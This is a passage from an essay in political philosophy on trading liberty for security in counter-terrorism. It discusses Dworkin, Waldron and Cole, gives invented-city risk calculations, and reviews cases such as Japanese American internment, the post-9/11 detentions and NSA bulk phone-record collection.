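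Dworkin returned to the subject in The New York Review of Books in February 2002. He argued that Americans were choosing what they owed to the resident and foreign aliens whom the new measures might catch. People who talk about a balance, he objected, imagine Americans deciding how much security and freedom they want for themselves, much as they might decide how many roads to build. That choice would be easy, he said, because the measures would affect most citizens very little. Dworkin also rejected the idea that suspects should get less protection when the crime is more serious. Courts do not give accused murderers less protection than accused embezzlers, and an innocent person suffers at least as great an injustice if the charge is murder.

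All of this depends on people having a right to the liberty in question, and some groups may have that right when others don't. Gerald Neuman, a legal scholar who replied to Cole, pointed out that a state has different duties to lawful immigrants, temporary visitors and people abroad who want a visa. Refusing somebody a visa may be unfair, but it is a much less serious hardship than locking up a resident.

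### Fair shares of a common burden

The argument so far explains what is wrong with measure B better than it explains why anyone should accept measure A. A resident who hates queues might say that the city has no right to take even nine hours. Garrett Cullity's *Liberty, Security, and Fairness* (*Journal of Ethics*, 2021) offers a theory that addresses both measures. It bases political obligation on a duty to contribute fairly to cooperative schemes that benefit everyone in them.

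The idea goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and to Rawls. *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness* (Arneson, 2011) illustrates it with a village under threat from bandits. The farmers take turns as sentries, and each loses some nights' sleep. A farmer who sleeps while the others keep watch, but refuses to take a turn, treats them unfairly. The people in the queues of measure A are in much the same position as the sentries.

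Cullity argues that the duty arises only if the scheme's benefits outweigh its burdens and it meets further conditions of fairness, including a fair distribution of both. Measure B distributes them unfairly because the detained residents are not taking a turn at a burden that others also bear. A village would be similarly unfair if it made one family stand guard every night of the year and justified this by saying that the total amount of guarding was the same.

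Cullity also distinguishes the restrictions that would be correct from those a government may legitimately impose. A fair procedure can produce a slightly wrong decision that people should still respect. So people who think the queues are too long may still have to stand in them if they had a fair say, but the people in detention may have had no say. Cole (2003), in *Security and Freedom*, observed that politicians find it easy to set citizens' safety against foreigners' liberty because foreigners have no voice in the political process.

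Not everyone who accepts the separateness of persons will accept this account. Nozick rejected the duty of fairness because he thought people could not put others in their debt by providing benefits nobody had asked for. On his view, measure A also needs a better defence. But a critic of measure B does not have to settle this disagreement, since both views condemn measure B.

### The rights of victims

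Those who defend harsh measures often reply that the victims of terrorism have rights as well. Michael Ignatieff (2004) makes this argument in *Democracy and the Lesser Evil*. He holds that in a terrorist emergency neither rights nor necessity should override the other. Because he counts security as a human right, he argues that a state that refuses ever to infringe one right may betray another. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in a reply to Cole, described protecting lives and protecting rights as partly incompatible demands. He wanted governments to reconcile them where possible, for instance by letting terrorist suspects choose from a list of lawyers cleared to see secret evidence. Where this fails, he thought a careful balance was the only option.

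Dworkin accepted that people have a right to the state's protection, and in 1970 he proposed a test for when that right competes with someone else's. A person has a competing right only if they could demand the protection as an individual, whether or not a majority agreed. Laws against assault pass the test because even a small, physically vulnerable minority could insist on them, while laws that keep the streets quiet fail because they rest on the wishes of a large majority. Any resident of the city can therefore demand that the police try to stop murderers. A resident could much less plausibly demand, as an individual, the detention of 1,000 neighbours to reduce their own risk by 1 in 200,000.

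One might object that about five people will die without either measure. If we compare one victim with one person in detention, the victim has more to lose, because losing one's life is worse than losing a year of liberty. Each resident faces only a tiny risk, but five deaths are just as serious when we don't yet know who will die.

But measure A also prevents five deaths. The victims' rights give the city a reason to adopt one of the measures, but not to prefer B. So those rights cannot justify putting the whole burden on 1,000 people when everyone could share it.

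If measure A were not available, the conflict would be real. Even then, a right to protection would not entitle people to every means that works. A patient with failing kidneys has a right to medical care but not to a stranger's kidney, even though losing one's life is worse than losing a kidney. Critics of detention can argue that people likewise have no right to be protected by taking a year of an innocent person's life. Ignatieff would answer that some dangers are too great for such a rule, and the disagreement would then be about how great the danger is.

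A more radical version of the reply holds that rights are worth nothing without security. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, examines this idea using Henry Shue's *Basic Rights*. In his 2003 article, he had suggested that people could respond to a new danger by keeping their liberty and accepting more risk, with leaders calling for courage instead of new powers. He now acknowledged that this choice makes no sense if rights are worth nothing without security. The claim is plausible for someone in the middle of a civil war, but less so for someone whose yearly risk of death has risen by 1 in 200,000. If everyone needs security to have rights, so do people in detention, whom some measures expose to violence from the state.

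### Safety for the people who lose liberty

Measure B is an inter-personal trade-off even though the detained residents are also potential victims of an attack. They bear all of the loss and receive at most a thousandth of the safety, which is too small a benefit to matter. In other cases, though, the people who lose liberty have much to gain.

In 2022 David McCabe, a philosopher at Colgate University, recalled a newspaper cartoon from the early 1990s, when Chicago was debating whether to give its police unusual powers against violent crime. The cartoon showed a map of the area, with a plea for the new powers coming from a city neighbourhood and an ACLU protest coming from the suburbs. The suburban residents could easily defend freedom because the violence was happening somewhere else.

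Suppose the invented city adopts a similar measure, in which police make frequent stops in one district of 100,000 people and each resident loses 87.6 hours a year. The total is again 8.76 million hours. Suppose also that four of the five people saved live in the district. Each resident's risk of death then falls by 1 in 25,000, which is worth about fourteen hours of expected life to someone with forty years left. Residents lose roughly six hours for each hour of expected life they gain, compared with five for everyone under measure A. Although the burden falls on only a tenth of the city, this is close to an intra-personal trade-off for the people in the district, so it would be odd for outsiders to reject it on their behalf.

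So a critic has to show both that a measure burdens one group more than others and how much safety that group gets in return. McCabe still worries about Chicago, because the state would restrict some citizens in ways that it does not restrict others. An average for a district can also hide how unevenly the burdens and benefits fall within it. If the police mostly stop young men, young men lose far more than 87.6 hours each, and part of the benefit goes to their neighbours.

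### Choosing before anyone knows their place

One could also defend measure B by having people judge it before they know whom it will affect. If the police draw the 1,000 names by lot, each resident has one chance in a thousand of losing 8,760 hours. The expected loss is 8.76 hours each, the same as under measure A. A resident who doesn't mind gambling could accept either measure, and it seems strange to call a measure unfair to people who had good reason to agree to it.

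A real lottery would weaken the complaint. Many people think a country that needs conscripts should choose them by lot, because this gives everyone's liberty the same weight. But governments do not search for terrorists at random. Suppose all 1,000 detainees come from a community of 20,000. Each member of that community then has a one in twenty chance of detention and an expected loss of 438 hours, while the other 980,000 residents have no chance of being detained. When those 980,000 vote for the measure, they already know that they will keep their own liberty.

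The defender can argue more abstractly that anyone might have been born into the community. Critics who rely on Rawls cannot simply dismiss this, since he too asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Yet Rawls thought that such people would protect everyone's basic liberties first and would not risk them for a good average outcome. Philosophers have long disputed whether he was right. If he was wrong, and the choosers would care only about the average, then imagining them adds nothing to the argument from totals. The detained residents can again reply that they have only one life and that they are the ones being detained in it.

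### Highways and taxes

Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, so a principle that forbade this would forbid government. Waldron himself raises this difficulty, using the example of a new highway that brings customers to some restaurants and ruins others on the old road. Ignatieff mentions taxation, which a majority imposes on citizens who may think it excessive. Nozick accepted much of what his principle implied here, and condemned most taxation for the benefit of others.

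Waldron is not, which is why his argument needs the premise about rights. The restaurant owners have lost something important, but they never had a right to passing trade. He thinks the stakes are much higher when a government detains members of a minority without trial, or spies on them, because it is then trading away rights, which were supposed to limit such trades.

This argument may put too much weight on the word "right". A bankrupt restaurant owner might have preferred a week in a cell to losing the business. But the cases also differ in how losses are spread over time. Someone who loses from a highway may gain from the next school or hospital, so over many years the losses are shared. Counter-terrorism measures tend to fall on the same people, because the same people look suspicious each time, and those people have little reason to expect that they will benefit later.

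### When the danger is very great

Almost none of these writers, including Waldron, thinks that every right holds regardless of the consequences. Dworkin accepted in his 2002 essay that if terrorists had nuclear or biological weapons and the means to use them, the threat could justify measures that were "unusual and, in themselves, unfair". Ignatieff thinks broad round-ups of suspects are always a mistake, so he would reject measure B in an ordinary emergency. But he accepts that preventive detention may be necessary against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

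Once critics admit this, a defender of balancing may say that they have accepted balancing after all and merely give liberty more weight. This is partly true. To decide whether an emergency is serious enough, Dworkin adopts Judge Learned Hand's rule, which multiplies the gravity of an evil by the likelihood that it will happen. The result is the same quantity as Waldron's *R*. If five expected deaths are too few to justify detaining 1,000 innocent people, and half a million would be enough, the threshold must lie somewhere between them, but no argument in this literature shows where.

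The size of a danger can also change the kind of trade-off a measure involves. Suppose an attack would kill 50,000 of the city's million people at random, and measure B would certainly prevent it. Each person in detention then avoids a one-in-twenty risk of death. Someone with forty years left to live would gain two years of expected life and lose one year of liberty. Detainees might accept that trade for their own sake, as people may when a danger threatens everyone at once, but they could still ask why only they should lose their liberty.

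Dworkin's position still differs from Posner and Vermeule's. He says a government that lowers its standards for suspects might defend the lower standards as fair, because the danger is greater, or as unfair but necessary to avoid a disaster. If it calls them fair, it has no reason to look for ways to spare innocent suspects, and can apply the lower standards to everyone in a broad category. If it calls them unfair but necessary, Dworkin thinks it must show, as far as practicable, that the unfair treatment is necessary for each person, and do what it can to reduce the harm. Ignatieff agrees that a necessary evil is still an evil, and that officials must justify it in public.

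Cole (2003), in *Their Liberties, Our Security*, accepts the word "balance" provided that the balancing respects the equal dignity and basic rights of everyone, including people who cannot vote. On any of these views, an innocent person released after a year in detention is entitled to an explanation and some form of redress from the city. If the city had only been choosing the best trade-off between liberty and security, it could reply that it had made no mistake and owed the person nothing.

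## What security is and how unequally it can be shared

The comparison of searches and detention in the invented city measured security by each resident's risk of death and gave every resident the same risk. Waldron questions both simplifications in "Safety and Security" (Nebraska Law Review, 2006). His 2012 chapter is a shorter version of that article.

He bases his complaint that philosophers neglect security partly on a search of two leading journals of political philosophy, which found no article with "security" in the title and seventy with "liberty" or "freedom". Even Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people set up governments to be secure, hardly explained the word. Hobbes did write that safety means "not mere survival in any condition" but a happy life as far as possible.

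### What a low risk of death leaves out

Security is more than a low probability of death or injury, which is how the pure safety conception defines it. A family that spends its days shut in a sealed room may run almost no risk from an attack, but nobody would call it secure. The pure safety conception still has some appeal, because terrorists kill and injure people and anyone can understand a death toll. Waldron insists that any richer idea of security must keep physical safety at its centre.

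The family has lost its way of life. For Waldron, a way of life includes daily routines and the ordinary hopes people have for a career, a family or an education. He doesn't think people can demand success in the name of security, but they can reasonably ask a government to protect what they have built up while pursuing an ordinary plan of life.

Legal procedures are part of this way of life too. People are used to the police needing a warrant to search a house, and to anyone under arrest getting a lawyer and an early hearing. Waldron argues that a government that changes these procedures in an emergency, even for good reasons, disrupts some of what it says it is protecting. Anyone who accepts this should avoid counting the same loss twice, as a loss of both liberty and security.

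Josette Daemen's definition of security in *Freedom, security, and the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) helps distinguish such claims. On her account, a person is secure against some risk in enjoying some good. In debates about terrorism the risk is usually an attack and the good is life, but a tenant can also be secure against eviction, and a worker against dismissal. So when a minister promises more security, it is fair to ask who will be more secure, and against what risk.

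### Fear and assurance

People want to be free from fear as well as from danger, but their fear doesn't always match the danger. Waldron imagines that many Americans in 2006 feared terrorism as much as would have been reasonable in Israel, where attacks were more frequent. It would seem condescending for their government to refuse to calm them with security measures on an Israeli scale, because their fear is real and can be debilitating. But relieving it may hurt other people, since some Americans might have felt safe only once the police had locked up every young Muslim man in their city.

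Waldron thinks it would be a mistake to avoid this problem by leaving fear out of the definition, since security need not be a simple or morally innocent goal. His position complicates criticism of "security theater". If fear is part of insecurity, a useless checkpoint that calms travellers makes them somewhat more secure, at least until they find out that it is useless. Critics can still object that the authorities are deceiving them.

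Jessica Wolfendale's *The concept of security in political Violence* offers an explanation for why people fear terrorism more than likelier dangers such as driving. An attacker treats the victim as someone whose pain doesn't matter. This shakes what she calls moral security, the belief that one's worth as a person limits what others may do. If she is right, the greater fear of terrorism is not simply a misjudgment of probability. The same reasoning applies to governments. Wolfendale says a state that fed, clothed and guarded its citizens would still undermine their security if it subjected them to a campaign of psychological fear.

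Feeling safe isn't enough to make people secure either. Waldron quotes the Book of Judges, in which spies from the tribe of Dan find the people of Laish living in security, "quiet and unsuspecting". The Danites later kill them and burn the town.

Waldron therefore adds assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that one will stay safe. He takes the idea from the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who called the care of security the principal object of law. Bentham, writing mainly about property, argued that humans, unlike animals, live by expectation, which lets them form a general plan and connect one part of life with the next. He thought the law must protect them from future losses as well as present ones, because beyond a certain point "the fear of losing prevents us from enjoying what we possess already". Waldron applies this to physical safety. Someone who survives a year of terror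 by luck turned out to be safe, but could not have relied on that safety when making plans.

Many people experienced this during the pandemic. Before vaccines, as Daemen observes, a vulnerable person could sometimes have met friends without falling ill, but could not know beforehand which meetings would be safe. Many such people stayed at home. Vaccination reduced the danger and gave them enough confidence to go out, so for them more security brought more freedom.

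### Secure liberty

If security means assured enjoyment of the things people value, it includes assured enjoyment of the liberties they value, such as freedom from arbitrary imprisonment. Protecting those liberties is therefore one way of providing security, but it does not follow that liberty and security never conflict.

Waldron considers this too hasty. Suppose investigators catch some bombers by collecting everyone's telephone records. People then have more assurance that they will survive a train journey but less that their calls are private. We may call both kinds of assurance "security", but the government must still choose between them. Waldron says critics should not "play wordgames" to obstruct this choice. Vermeule agrees that redefining the terms does not resolve the conflict.

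### Whether security comes before every other right

The claim that rights are worth nothing without security is used to argue for security. Waldron examined this claim by drawing on Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980), which argued that nobody can fully enjoy any right while others can credibly threaten them with violence for using it. For example, a right to attend political meetings is worth little to someone who expects to be beaten at the door. On this argument, physical security is a precondition of every other right, so a civil libertarian who opposes security measures may seem to be undermining those rights.

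Waldron replies that a necessary condition need not have absolute priority. He would have to start astronaut training now to visit the moon, but he has no reason to start because he will never go. A necessary condition is worth supplying only if the other conditions can also be met. It would also be perverse to value security only for the sake of rights and then spend everything on security and nothing on the rights. A government that banned all political meetings to protect the people who attend them would defeat its own purpose.

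This reply works only against someone who values security purely as a means. Waldron admits that many people cling to life even when they have little freedom left to enjoy, and thinks a theory of security should respect this. But anyone who defends security on that ground gives up the argument from preconditions. They are treating survival as one great good among others, and have to say how much of the other goods should be given up for it.

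Security also comes in degrees. Shue's argument shows that people need enough of it to use their rights, which is much less than a government could provide. A yearly risk of ten in a million keeps hardly anyone away from a meeting. Shue also counted subsistence and certain liberties, including freedom of movement, as basic rights, so his argument doesn't support a government that would sacrifice everything else to safety.

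The Italian legal philosopher Anna Pintore (2010), reviewing Waldron's book, agreed with much of his case against the balance metaphor but complained that, despite his careful distinctions, he ends up letting even peripheral rights always override security. Her complaint doesn't fit his 2012 chapter, where he says that we need "some balance" between enjoying a value and securing the conditions for it. His use of the word there shows how hard it is to avoid, even for a critic of the metaphor.

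### Security as a public good

If each person needs security, it matters whether protecting a country protects everyone in it. Economists call something a public good when nobody can exclude a particular person from it and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The American economist Mancur Olson gave defence and policing as basic examples. A government cannot feasibly withdraw the army's protection from one resident who refuses to pay for it.

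In *Security and democratic equality*, Brian Milstein (2020) finds a similar idea in the usual defence of emergency powers, which he traces to Hobbes. This defence holds that because the danger threatens everyone equally, a stronger state protects everyone equally, and all citizens have the same interest in giving it more power. There is then no need to ask how much security each citizen receives.

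Waldron calls the economists' description "a bit of a cheat". Everybody shares membership of a country that its enemies have not attacked, but we can't tell from this how safe any particular member is. The description does fit part of counter-terrorism. When the police break up a group that was planning to bomb a railway station, they protect everyone who might have passed through it, and one traveller's protection doesn't reduce another's.

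In other respects it fits badly. Some people are more exposed than others. When bombers attacked buses in Israel, poor Israelis were more exposed because they had no other way to travel. The authorities also decide which threats to fight. In Colgate University's *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties* (2022), McCabe points out that Chicago had 797 murders in 2021, a rate that would exceed the death toll of September 11 within four years, and asks how national security differs from the security of fellow nationals. Some measures also protect most people by endangering a few. If the police have orders to shoot suspected terrorists on sight, anyone who resembles a suspect is in more danger.

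Ian Loader and Neil Walker, who write about policing, think security is public in a deeper sense, because it depends on the quality of people's relations with one another. They argue that very aggressive policing might make some people safer while damaging the security that everyone shares. Waldron finds this plausible up to a point, but he warns against replacing individual safety with an "amiable" idea of community. His caution also matters for distribution, because someone who treats security as belonging to the whole community can overlook the members who have least of it, just as someone who looks only at totals can.

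### Unequal shares of safety

Suppose everyone in another invented city of a million people starts with a 10-in-a-million yearly risk of violent death. The city then gives armed police wide discretion to act against suspected bombers. For 900,000 people, the risk falls to 4 in a million. For the other 100,000, who look more like the suspects, it rises to 40 in a million because the police sometimes mistake them for bombers.

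The expected number of deaths has now fallen from 10 to 7.6, with 3.6 in the larger group and 4 in the smaller. By the pure safety conception, the city as a whole has become more secure. Yet people in the smaller group face four times the risk they did before and ten times the risk their neighbours face. More than half of the expected deaths are now among a tenth of the population.

Waldron suggests thinking of two matrices, one for how liberty is spread across groups and one for security. The table below shows how security is spread and adds two alternative measures.

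| Measure | Risk per million in the group of 900,000 | Risk per million in the group of 100,000 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wide police discretion | 4 | 40 | 7.6 |
| Discretion under stricter rules | 7 | 14 | 7.7 |
| Guards and searches for everyone | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Waldron asks whether a government should maximise security regardless of who gets it, guarantee everybody a minimum, or share it out by a principle of justice. Here, each answer leads to a different policy. A government that maximises security will choose wide discretion. If it first promises that nobody's risk will exceed 15 in a million, it will choose the stricter rules. If it follows Rawls and allows an inequality only when it benefits the people who have least, it will choose guards and searches for everyone.

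Hobbes seems to support maximising. He held that a sovereign has done his duty if he has tried to provide for the welfare of as many people as possible for as long as possible, since he can act only through general laws. Waldron points out that Hobbes never shows why a sovereign must always act through general laws. A general law may turn out badly for people nobody could have identified beforehand, whereas police officers acting on a description of a suspect choose whom they put at risk.

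A guaranteed minimum also has a weakness, because it protects people from extreme danger but not from smaller increases in risk imposed for others' benefit. Under the stricter rules, the smaller group's risk rises from 10 to 14 so that others can be safer, and the guarantee allows this because 14 is below the ceiling of 15.

In the Nebraska article, Waldron also asks whether sheer survival trumps distributive justice. There is a strong case that it does, since a dead person has no use for a fair share of anything, and a simple count gives every life the same weight. In the table, choosing equal risks over wide discretion means 0.4 more expected deaths a year, or two more every five years.

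But the city is dividing risks, which it can do more or less evenly, rather than choosing which named people will live. The philosopher Véronique Munoz Darde argues that, in social policy, numbers alone matter less than what each person can reasonably claim from others. As with detention, each of the 900,000 can reasonably ask for protection from bombers, but can hardly ask to have their own risk cut by 6 in a million when that adds 30 in a million to someone else's.

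Numbers surely matter, though. If everyone's risk without a new measure were 100 in a million, and only wide discretion would reduce it, the smaller group would gain too, because its risk would fall to 40 in a million. Its members could regret the inequality and still prefer the measure. The appeal to survival is therefore strongest when no fairer measure would work, and a government that relies on this appeal ought to have looked for one.

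Saving the most lives and helping the people in most danger often require the same policy. The first countries to vaccinate against the coronavirus began with the people most likely to become seriously ill, which was also a good way to prevent deaths. The two aims conflict in the invented city because the police protect one group in ways that endanger another.

### The killing of Jean Charles de Menezes

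On 22 July 2005, police officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, at Stockwell station on the London Underground. Bombers had killed 52 people on the city's transport two weeks before, and the officers were watching for another attack. They said he looked and acted like one of their suspects, but he was innocent. Waldron writes that Britain's anti-terrorist measures, which included instructions to use deadly force, made him "radically less safe". If we ask only whose liberty a government gives up for other people's security, we leave out what happened to him, because he lost his own security.

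One death shows how a security measure can endanger someone, but not how much it raised the risk for people like the man who died. Stopping a real bomber would also have protected young men who resembled the suspects, since they too travelled by Underground and some of the people the bombers had killed were Muslims. These men were less safe on balance only if the measure raised their risk from the police by more than it reduced their risk from terrorists. That reduction is uncertain. Zedner, in a review of Waldron's book, questions his apparent assumption that infringing liberties increases safety.

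In 2007 a court convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaking health and safety laws in the case. London's mayor, Ken Livingstone, called the verdict "disastrous" for anti-terrorist police. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2007) associates him with a "realist" view of policing, on which only the number of deaths and injuries matters. Someone who holds this view might regret a mistaken shooting but accept it as part of a policy that saves more lives than it takes. In reply, the article distinguishes what others do to us from what we collectively decide to do. The police act in the public's name, unlike terrorists, who attack it from outside.

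This difference affects how we should interpret the figure of 40 in a million. If terrorists were causing the extra deaths in the smaller group, its members could complain that the city was neglecting them, but if police officers are causing them, the complaint is that the city is killing some of its residents to protect the rest. A realist can correctly reply that the same number of people die in both cases, but the city can change its instructions to the police much more easily than it can change terrorists' plans.

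Waldron thinks that an unequal policy may also reduce the security of the people it favours. If the state can endanger somebody else for my sake today, it may endanger me for someone else's tomorrow. He concedes that many white Americans could safely dismiss this worry after 2001. But their security would then depend on not looking Arab, whereas before it had depended on being American, and he counts this change as a loss. Many people could probably bear it without much trouble. A more practical problem is that nobody can be sure whom a frightened police officer will take for a suspect. Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, had little reason to expect that London police would mistake him for a suicide bomber, as they did when they shot him dead in 2005.

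## Who lost liberty in past emergencies, and what safety it bought

If the distributive critique describes real emergencies, government measures should mostly take liberty from a limited group and give most of any added safety to other people. Invented cities show only that this can happen, so the table lists five measures that the United States and Britain used. Four affected particular groups, and the last covered almost everyone with a telephone.

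| Measure | People affected | Why the government chose them | Security gain shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internment of Japanese Americans, from 1942 | About 110,000 | Japanese ancestry | None |
| US detentions on immigration charges, 2001–2002 | 762 | Immigration violations that agents found while following tips | No terrorism charges |
| US special registration, from 2002 | More than 80,000 | Sex, age and nationality | No known terrorism convictions |
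| British detention without trial, 2001–2005 | 16 | Foreign nationality and ministers' suspicion | Unknown, because the evidence was largely secret |
| US bulk collection of phone records, 2001–2015 | Nearly everyone | No selection | No plot discovered |

### The internment of Japanese Americans

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Army removed people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and confined them in inland camps. Cole's Boston Review essay puts their number at 110,000, including 70,000 American citizens. A law of 1798 already let the president detain citizens of an enemy country in wartime without evidence against them individually. The Army extended the same presumption of disloyalty to Americans of Japanese descent. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who pressed for the removal, admitted that many of them had become Americanized, but wrote that "the racial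 strains are undiluted".

A commission that Congress set up to study the internment concluded in 1983 that military necessity had not justified it. The commission found no documented act of spying or sabotage by a Japanese American or a Japanese resident on the West Coast. Confinement alone can't explain that record, because most of them had been free for months after Pearl Harbor. Hawaii was closer to the fighting, and about 158,000 of its people, more than a third, had Japanese ancestry. The authorities there detained fewer than 2,000 of them, and no sabotage followed.

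People in Hawaii did give up liberty for their safety. The whole territory lived under martial law, with a curfew and military courts for civilians. Japanese residents who were not citizens faced extra restrictions, but most restrictions applied to everyone. On the mainland, the Army imposed far heavier restrictions on one group, people of Japanese ancestry.

### The detentions after September 2001

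Within two months of the September 11 attacks, American authorities had detained more than 1,200 citizens and foreigners, at least for questioning. *The September 11 Detainees* (2003), a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest official account of what followed. It covers the 762 foreigners the government detained on immigration charges in connection with the investigation during the first eleven months. Almost all were men. A third came from Pakistan, and the next largest group from Egypt. Nearly two-thirds of the arrests took place in New York.

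Most of the detainees had overstayed a visa or entered the country illegally, and the authorities would probably never have pursued them for this alone. The FBI found them by following up tips from the public, who sent more than 96,000 in the first week. One caller was suspicious of a grocery store because "numerous Middle Eastern men" ran it around the clock. New York police stopped three Middle Eastern men for a traffic violation and found plans for a school in their car. The next day their employer confirmed that they were working on the building, but they stayed in detention. When agents in New York went looking for one person and found others without valid papers, they arrested the others too and treated them as part of the terrorism investigation.

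The Justice Department then refused to release anyone on this list until the FBI had cleared them of links to terrorism. Fine (2003), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told a Senate committee that officials had expected clearance to take a few days or weeks. It took 80 days on average, and the FBI cleared fewer than 3 per cent of the detainees within three weeks. For 762 people, that adds up to about 167 years, though some of them would have spent part of that time in custody anyway. Ibrahim Turkmen, a Turkish citizen, had a judge's permission to leave the country and a plane ticket, but the immigration service detained him for nearly four more months. The 84 detainees in a federal prison in Brooklyn spent 23 hours a day locked in their cells.

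None of the 762 detainees faced charges connected with terrorism, and most had been deported by June 2003, according to Scoop's *Post 911 detainees were deprived of rights*. Officials claimed in late 2001 that ten or twelve of the people detained in the wider round-up might be linked to al-Qaeda, according to Cole's *Terrorizing Immigrants in the Name of Fighting Terrorism* (2002). But Migration Policy Institute research cited in McCormick's *David Cole, Enemy Aliens* (2004) credited the government's main successes to intelligence work abroad, cooperation between police forces and information from arrests overseas.

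The government had plausible reasons for the detentions. One senior official recalled that colleagues recognized releasing the wrong person could have "catastrophic consequences." The deputy attorney general told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that a person in detention posed no threat, so agents could concentrate on suspects who were still at large. Suppose that, at the time of arrest, each of the 762 detainees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preparing an attack that would kill 100 people, and that detention would prevent it. Holding them all would save 76 lives on average, which is a strong reason to hold them while the FBI makes inquiries. If a week of inquiries turned up nothing and reduced the chance to 1 in 100,000, holding them all any longer would save less than one life on average.

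Much therefore depended on how quickly the FBI made those inquiries, and it assigned too few people to them. New York agents who had made an arrest usually moved on to the next lead. The bureau was more careful with the watch list it ran for airlines in the same weeks. It had guidelines on whom to include and worked hard to remove people who had no connection to terrorism. FBI offices outside New York also tried to separate real suspects from people whom agents had met by chance. Fine did not object to holding foreigners whom the FBI suspected, but thought New York should have made the same distinction.

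David Martin, a former general counsel of the immigration service, defended part of the policy in testimony that McCormick discusses. He argued that people in the country illegally have no legitimate complaint when the government starts deportation proceedings, even if agents found them while looking for terrorists, but he thought that many detentions had lasted too long. That distinction is sensible, since even someone who may have no right to remain in the country after overstaying a visa has a right not to spend months in jail because the FBI has other work.

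### Special registration

In 2002 the US immigration service began requiring men and boys aged sixteen and over from certain countries to report to its offices, where officials fingerprinted, photographed and questioned them. The list grew to 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities. More than 80,000 people already living in the United States registered, and the government began deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 of them. The programme produced no known terrorism convictions.

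Registration took far less from most people than detention did, but it required no suspicion. Even a tip about a man and a rented truck is weak evidence about him as an individual, which his passport is not. The method also had an obvious flaw, because a terrorist could stay at home, while people who obeyed risked deportation if they had a visa problem.

McCormick cites Cole's estimate that by May 2003 the government had detained more than 5,000 people in its anti-terrorism campaign. This figure includes arrests through registration and through a drive to deport foreigners who had ignored removal orders. More than 300,000 people were under such orders, and the drive gave priority to the 6,000 who were Arab or Muslim. Prosecutors charged five of the detainees, including two American citizens, with crimes related to terrorism.

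The Department of Homeland Security took every country off the list in 2011. By then it was collecting much the same information from foreign visitors generally, and it judged that registering some nationalities separately no longer added to security. The newer systems did not exist in 2002, but their later use shows that a fairer measure could serve the same purpose.

### The Belmarsh detainees

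The British law that allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial affected only sixteen people, several of whom were in Belmarsh prison in London. When the Law Lords ruled against it in December 2004, most of them accepted that Britain faced a public emergency that threatened the life of the nation, though Lord Hoffmann denied this. Macdonald shows that some accepted it reluctantly. Three judges admitted to doubts but treated the matter as mainly one for politicians.

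The judges deferred to ministers about the danger but rejected the remedy, because the authorities were managing British suspects without it. The detainees were also free to go to any country that would take them. This was hard to reconcile with a belief that they were extremely dangerous, since a terrorist could plan an attack on Britain from France.

Nobody outside the government can say how much safety the detentions provided, because much of the evidence was secret. Some of the sixteen detainees may well have been dangerous. The judgment exposed an inconsistency between the treatment of foreign and British suspects, which Parliament could in principle have removed by locking up British suspects as well. But once the law had to apply to British citizens too, Parliament chose the milder option of control orders, which restricted suspects of any nationality without imprisoning them.

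### The phone records of nearly everyone

From late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. At first it acted on the president's authority alone, and from May 2006 under orders from the court that oversees intelligence surveillance. Those orders relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine, Chairman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, told Congress that telephone companies handed over the date, time and duration of nearly every call and the numbers involved, but not what anybody said.

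An analyst could search the records only by starting from a number that one of 22 officials had approved, on reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The search could then extend to that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach 100 numbers at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. A few hundred starting numbers could therefore bring in the records of a great many people who had done nothing suspicious. The burden was not perfectly equal, because people whose relatives or friends had links to a suspect were more likely to come up in a search.

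The board that Medine chaired is an independent agency that Congress set up on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. After classified briefings, it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. According to the summary by Free Government Information, the board also found no instance in which the programme directly helped to uncover an unknown plot. In one case the programme arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the recommendation to end the programme.

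The board also concluded that the programme was illegal. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, and the board thought "relevant" would lose its meaning if it covered the calls of a whole country. Posner and Vermeule had used the ACLU's alarm about this section as their example of panic among civil libertarians. Their reading of the text was reasonable, but by the time their book came out, the government was using the section to collect nearly everybody's phone records.

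The programme became public in June 2013, when The Guardian published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. After the public controversy, Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 (Landau and Lubin, 2020). A narrower programme replaced it and did little better. Between 2015 and 2019, the NSA issued fifteen reports that drew on the records, and two of them gave the FBI new information. One led to a check on a person but no further action, and the other led to an investigation (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of problems complying with the law.

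The contrast with the other cases supports the distributive critique only in part. Complaints about the immigration detentions had been muted, but when Americans learned that this programme affected all of them, they objected and Congress acted within two years. However, the programme had run for almost twelve years before they found out. A government can waste the majority's liberty too, if the majority doesn't know about it.

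### Cole's case against double standards

In "Their Liberties, Our Security", Cole argues from the American cases against double standards for citizens and foreigners. He says that they are wrong in themselves, that they weaken security, and that the government later extends measures first used on foreigners to citizens.

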